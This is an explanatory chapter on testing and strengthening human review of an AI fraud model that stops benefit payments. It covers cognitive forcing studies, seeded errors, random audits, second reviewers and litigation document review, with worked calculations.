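Most research on oversight focuses on the person using the system. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that a more important question is whether the person subject to a decision can still understand, question and reshape it. A caseworker could judge a claim very well even though the claimant has no way to reply.

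The claimant can reasonably demand the reasons for the decision, including which facts counted against her and how the model's score affected it. She can also demand details of the review, of which the caseworker's name is only a small part. She can demand a chance to submit the letter from the farm, and a new decision by someone with the power to restore her payments and repay what she lost. How far she can enforce these demands depends on the agency's statutory duties.

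Ji also discusses research on recourse, the ways a person could reverse an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the result to change. For the seasonal worker, it might read: "If you had had one employer this year, your payments would have continued." This could describe the model accurately, but she can't change the employers she has already had, and she may not find farm work with a single employer next year either. Later researchers therefore require that the suggested change be feasible for the person.

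Even a feasible change would be the wrong remedy here, because her record was accurate and the mistake was treating it as a sign of fraud. She needs a way to challenge that inference, and the agency needs to apply the result to the other seasonal workers whose payments it stopped for the same reason, including those who never appealed.

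## Ways to strengthen review and test whether it works

An agency can try to improve review by changing what its caseworkers see, what they do first or how many claims they handle. These changes all take time, and the evidence for some of them is mixed, so the agency also has to test whether its caseworkers catch more errors than before.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

A caseworker who sees the model's label "fraudulent, 0.97" before she opens a file may read it looking for fraud. In one form of cognitive forcing, she records her own answer before seeing the model's, so that any disagreement gives her a reason to look again.

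*To Trust or to Think* reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers counted all three requirements as cognitive forcing.

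When the AI was wrong, participants chose the right ingredient 27% of the time with cognitive forcing and 8% of the time when the suggestion appeared at once. People without any AI were right 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Over all the questions, participants did about equally well with the two designs (57% and 56%), which suggests that those who had to think first made less use of the right suggestions. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so a short delay may work as well as asking people to answer first.

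Later results are mixed. The heart-sound trial found no benefit from judging first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy demanding thought. Training has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after learning about common reasoning mistakes, but similar training did not help medical students.

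The wording of the prompt may matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested different prompts with 214 people who reviewed the plans and drafts of an AI writing assistant. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, but participants thought it was more helpful, so an agency that let its caseworkers choose the prompt might end up with the weaker one. Combining the two prompts may have been no better than using one.

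Another approach is to ask the reviewer a narrower question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared participants who saw the model's two leading answers with participants who solved parts of the problem without seeing its answers. On questions where the model had low confidence, seeing the two answers helped people a lot when the model was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. Solving parts of the problem did not produce this gap, but on the questions the model got right, people who did this scored 25 points lower than those who saw its answers. The agency could ask a caseworker whether a claimant's payslips match the harvest dates, without showing her the score, but she would then lose the model's help when it is right.

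Forming an independent view also takes longer than checking someone else's. At ten minutes per claim instead of two, a caseworker would review 42 claims in a seven-hour day instead of 210.

### Explanations and flags

An explanation helps a reviewer most if it makes the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. For example, the explanation "The payslip on page 12 shows a higher income than the claim" directs the caseworker to a page she can check in seconds. "Several employers in one year" may accurately explain why the model flagged an honest seasonal worker, but it doesn't help her find out whether he is honest.

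The agency could also stop the software from recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

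This change would take little work, since the agency would only have to replace "stop payment" with a description such as "four employers in 12 months". The description could still mislead a caseworker who takes several employers as a sign of fraud. Flags may also make caseworkers less likely to follow good advice.

### Independent information

Reviewers add most when they can recognise errors in the cases where the model is weak. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual article on software security, expresses this with a formula based on work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985. Let *b* be the probability that the model gets a particular claim wrong, and *t* the probability that the reviewer would miss an error on that claim. If she reviews every claim, and the two probabilities describe separate chances on each claim, then

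share of claims with an uncorrected error = average(b) × average(t) + Cov(b, t).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors on the kinds of claim the model gets wrong. Suppose the agency receives two kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Share of claims | Model is wrong | Reviewer would miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 2% | 20% |
| Unusual | 10% | 42% | 80% |

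On average, the model is wrong on 6% of claims and the reviewer would miss 26% of errors. Multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 1.56% of claims ending with an uncorrected error. The true figure is 3.72%, because most of the model's errors are on the unusual claims, where the reviewer is also more likely to miss them.

Phoning employers could reduce this number. If calls about the 1,000 unusual claims cut the reviewer's miss rate on them from 80% to 30%, 162 errors would remain. At 20 minutes a call, this would take about 333 hours. Calls about the 9,000 ordinary claims would take 3,000 hours and leave 336 errors, even if they revealed every error on those claims. The agency should therefore focus on the claims the model handles badly, but it first has to find out which ones those are.

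### A second reviewer

A second person can help if she judges the case independently. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this arrangement, rather than running it with real teams, by recombining more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than giving a person the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. It also usually did better than advice with an explanation, except on a task where people alone were barely better than chance.

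However, when the AI was wrong, the arrangement was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who had received the AI's advice. People who had judged correctly before seeing wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The arrangement still made fewer errors overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and tie-breakers accepted its right answers far more often than people who had already given a different answer did. An agency that wants fewer errors overall might choose it, but one that mainly wants to prevent wrongly stopped payments should measure those errors separately.

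The benefit also depends on how often the person and the AI make the same mistakes. Of the 1,000 referred claims, the model alone gets 700 right and the caseworker alone gets 780 right. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 388 claims, and a tie-breaker who is right 78% of the time would bring the number of correct decisions to about 849. But they make the same mistake on 140 claims, and these never reach the tie-breaker because the two agree. They disagree on only 240 claims, so the number of correct decisions is about 807.

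In Berger and colleagues' data, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Breast-screening programmes already pay for a second reader, and MASAI suggests that software can reduce how often they need one. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that programmes vary in what information they share between readers. A second reader who sees the first reader's marks does not give a fully independent opinion.

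### Limits on caseload

Most of these remedies require more time per case, so an agency that adopts them without changing its targets may only make its caseworkers rush more. It could cap their caseload, but it would then need a rule for the claims above the cap. Suppose five caseworkers can each review 42 claims a day, and the software proposes to stop 300 payments. If unreviewed payments stop automatically, 90 families lose their payments without any review. If payments continue until someone reads the file, the cap protects those families, but the agency may pay some fraudulent claims for longer.

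Ghanem proposes a different approach for large volumes of reversible decisions. An accountable person sets limits within which the software may act alone, and reviewers check a sample of its decisions afterwards. He predicts that this would catch more errors than asking people to approve everything, but presents it as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. The approach would suit sorting letters better than stopping payments, since paying a family back later may not undo an eviction.

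### Seeded errors

A tester can measure how well reviewers detect errors by adding wrong outputs to their queue for which the correct answers are known. The share of these errors that reviewers correct is an estimate of their detection rate. The tester should also add outputs known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers change those.

For years, airports have used software that adds stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to the scans of real bags and records whether the security officer notices them. Many countries require such a system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules require officers who miss too many of the added items to take further training and pass a test before they return to screening. At the airport in this study, officers found 88% of the added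 items.

The number of seeded errors an agency needs depends on how precise an estimate it wants. For a 95% margin of error of *m* on either side of the detection rate *d*, the number is about

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m².

If the agency expects a detection rate of 60%, it needs about 93 seeded errors for a margin of ten percentage points, and 369 for a margin of five. It needs that many for each group it measures separately, so estimates for ten groups would need about 930 at the wider margin. If a caseworker reviews 210 claims a day and one in 50 is a seeded error, she will reach 93 after about 22 working days.

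The test must not harm anyone, so the agency could use copies of closed claims with the names changed and make sure the software discards each decision after recording it.

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the airport images, and after correcting for the way they had chosen the sample, they found that 34% looked unrealistic in some way. In some, the added object seemed to pass through another item or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If reviewers recognise a share *k* of the seeded errors as fake and correct them for that reason, their measured detection rate will be

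k + (1 − k)d.

If caseworkers detect 60% of real errors but can recognise a quarter of the seeded ones as tests, the measured detection rate would be 70%. Caseworkers could also warn one another about seeded claims they have seen. Ghanem recommends keeping the test cases confidential and replacing them regularly.

Tests of AI systems that review scientific papers offer some guidance on making seeded errors realistic, though human reviewers may respond to such errors differently. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that puts a few errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, in each altered copy of a paper and includes a clean copy to reveal false alarms. Seeded errors may still be easier to find than real ones, since the AI systems in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) did worse on real errors than on seeded ones. Testers also need to check that the seeded errors are valid. *Benchmarking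 Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 of its seeded errors, of which only 33 were judged valid.

Missing information is particularly hard to test for. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In each of the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. The honest seasonal worker's file also lacks evidence if nobody has asked for a letter from the farm. If the agency plants only visible contradictions, such as two different incomes, it won't learn whether its caseworkers notice missing evidence.

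Even realistic seeded errors can give a misleading detection rate if the tester puts them in the wrong claims. In the example with ordinary and unusual claims, errors seeded at random across the caseload would suggest a detection rate of 74%. But most of the model's own errors are on unusual claims, and the reviewer would catch only 38% of the errors the model makes. Ghanem proposes testing reviewers on both kinds of error and dividing their miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on the seeded ones. A ratio of one indicates that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Here the ratio is 62% divided by 26%, or about 2.4. The agency could make its test more realistic by including copies of the 14 claims that seasonal workers won on appeal.

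Seeding may also make reviewers more alert. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' (2026) *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for a letter T among similar shapes. They missed fewer of the rare real targets when the researchers added extra targets and told them afterwards where each one had been. False alarms did not increase. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped because they led people to expect more targets, and that they helped most with real targets that resembled them.

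If the same holds for caseworkers, seeding forged payslips might help them catch forged payslips but not notice when farm workers had been wrongly flagged. Their detection rate might also fall if the agency stopped seeding.

### Random audits

To learn what happens to claims that nobody reviews, the agency needs to choose some of them at random and establish the right answers, because seeded errors can't show this.

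The agency's 9,000 unreferred claims contain 300 errors, or 3.3%. A random sample of 300 claims would include about 10 of them on average. If the auditor finds 10, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 1.8% to 6.0%, so the 9,000 claims probably contain between 160 and 540 errors. The agency would know that it has a serious problem, but not whether the number of errors is closer to 200 or 500. Auditing four times as many claims, 1,200, and finding 40 errors would narrow the range to about 220 to 410, which is roughly half as wide.

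If the auditor finds no errors in *n* claims, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, as it was for the cleaning robot's episodes. This limit, known as the rule of three, comes from (1 − p)ⁿ, the approximate probability of finding no errors when a share *p* of the claims is wrong, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With no errors in 300 claims, the limit is about 1%, which still allows for up to 90 errors among the 9,000. A clean sample of 30 claims is much weaker evidence, because at the agency's true error rate of 3.3%, a sample that small would contain no errors about 36% of the time.

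The calculations assume that the auditor always finds the right answer, but an audit's accuracy depends on the auditor's independent judgement. About five of the 10 errors in the sample would involve honest seasonal workers. If the auditor reads the same files and shares the model's assumption about people with several employers, she will record the model's labels for all five claims as correct, and the agency will estimate 150 errors instead of 300.

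False findings can instead make the estimated error rate too high. Suppose another auditor recognises 60% of the errors and wrongly objects to 3% of the right outputs. In the sample of 300 she would find about six real errors and report about nine that don't exist. She would estimate the error rate at 5%, and the model would have been right about most of the claims she listed. It would help to hide the model's output from her, let her phone employers and have a second auditor check her findings. But if a proper investigation takes a day, 300 claims would occupy one caseworker for more than a year.

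The agency can use the same method on claims that caseworkers did review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, and requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement. If caseworkers correct 180 of the 300 errors among the 1,000 referred claims and wrongly change 35 correct outputs, they accept the other 785 outputs, of which 120 are wrong.

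An audit of 100 accepted outputs would find about 15 errors on average, which would suggest that caseworkers missed about 118 in all. Since they corrected 180, their detection rate would be about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 71%. The agency would also have to check the overrides to know that 180 of them were right. This method takes more work than seeding, but it measures how well caseworkers detect the model's own errors, and there are no artificial errors for them to recognise.

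### Document review in litigation

Lawyers already combine human labels, a model and a random audit in technology-assisted review. In an American civil case, each side can ask the other for relevant documents, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. A typical review has five steps:

1. Lawyers label some of the documents as relevant or not relevant.
2. Software trains a model on these labels and ranks the remaining documents.
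3. Lawyers label more documents, often ones the model has selected, and the software updates the ranking.
4. The lawyers read the documents above a cut-off and discard the rest unread.
5. They read a random sample of the discarded pile to estimate how many relevant documents it contains.

The main measure of success is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found:

recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + relevant documents missed).

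Suppose lawyers with a million documents find 40,000 relevant ones and discard 900,000 unread. A random sample of 2,399 discarded documents contains 12 relevant ones, or 0.5%. The discarded pile therefore contains about 4,500 relevant documents, and recall is about 90%. Given sampling error, recall is probably between 84% and 95%.

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, an employment discrimination case in New York, was an early test of this method. In 2012 Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck allowed the defendant to use it on about three million emails. The plan included a final check of 2,399 discarded documents. The plaintiffs objected that the plan set no standard for deciding whether the results were accurate enough. Peck thought it was too early to settle this because nobody had yet seen how well the software would perform.

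The plaintiffs also raised Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a response to a document request certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable. Peck held that the lawyer does not have to certify that the response is complete, which no lawyer could honestly do with millions of emails under any search method.

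The signature identifies a lawyer who is responsible for the search, but only the sample provides an estimate of what the search missed, and it does so without anyone having read most of the discarded documents. A lawyer who relies on both can explain why the search was reasonable without claiming to have checked everything.

Lawyers still dispute how to measure recall and how much is enough. A low error rate in the discarded pile doesn't guarantee high recall. If the lawyers in the example had found only 4,000 relevant documents instead of 40,000, the same sample would imply recall of only 47%, although 99.5% of the discarded documents would still be irrelevant. The estimate also depends on which documents the lawyers include. If they remove documents with a keyword search before the model ranks the rest, a sample of only the ranked documents will not show what the keywords missed.

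If the lawyers who labelled the training documents misunderstood what was relevant, they may make the same mistake when they read the sample. Their opponents can ask for someone else to read it, or for the lawyers to judge it without knowing how the software ranked each document. Recall also gives every relevant document equal weight, so a search that finds 90% of them may still miss the one email that would decide the case.

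### Validating review like any other safeguard

Several works from 2026 propose that organisations test human review before they rely on it, much as Green wants agencies to do before they adopt an algorithm. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, requires an organisation to first assess a system's risk without counting any safeguards. The organisation then specifies human review as one safeguard and validates it as part of the whole workflow. Under this framework, the benefits agency would have to ask what harm its software could do if caseworkers approved everything. It could not call the system low-risk just because caseworkers had to approve each stop.

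Many of the framework's authors work for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA and IQVIA, which have a commercial interest in the use of such agents. They based it partly on 18 interviews and applied it to four kinds of pharmaceutical work. They acknowledge that someone still has to test whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions using it.

A legal commentary on Mondaq separates three things that organisations often call a "control". The first is the written promise, such as "a person reviews every stopped payment". The second is the arrangement that makes the promise work, including the reviewer's training, information, time and power to refuse. The third is evidence that the arrangement worked in practice, which requires more than a signature.

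Ghanem suggests measurements that could supply better evidence. The table applies some of them to the agency.

| Condition | What the agency could measure |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors that caseworkers catch without the model's help |
| Time | Typical review time, compared with the time a careful review takes |
| Independent judgement | Share of decisions with an answer recorded before the model's |
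| Vigilance | Changes in the detection rate over weeks or months |
| Power to stop the system | Time that caseworkers need to halt it in a practice drill |

These measurements mostly concern individual reviewers. Gaube and colleagues also recommend oversight by people who look for patterns across many cases and by compliance staff who can enforce legal duties. A caseworker might see one seasonal worker's claim and notice nothing wrong, while an analyst comparing a year of claims could notice that the software had flagged almost every farm worker. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a high detection rate would be weak evidence of good oversight if caseworkers mainly caught spelling mistakes.

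None of these works shows that organisations that validate review in this way cause less harm, but the agency could start with a modest test. Before introducing the software, it could require caseworkers to catch at least 60% of the software's wrong proposals to stop payments and change no more than 5% of its correct outputs. It would repeat the test whenever it raised the caseload or retrained the model, since new pseudo-labels can produce new kinds of error. Suppose caseworkers catch 42 of 93 seeded errors, or 45%, with a confidence interval of 35% to 55%. Review has then failed the test, and the agency should let payments continue while it gives caseworkers more time or better information and tests them again.
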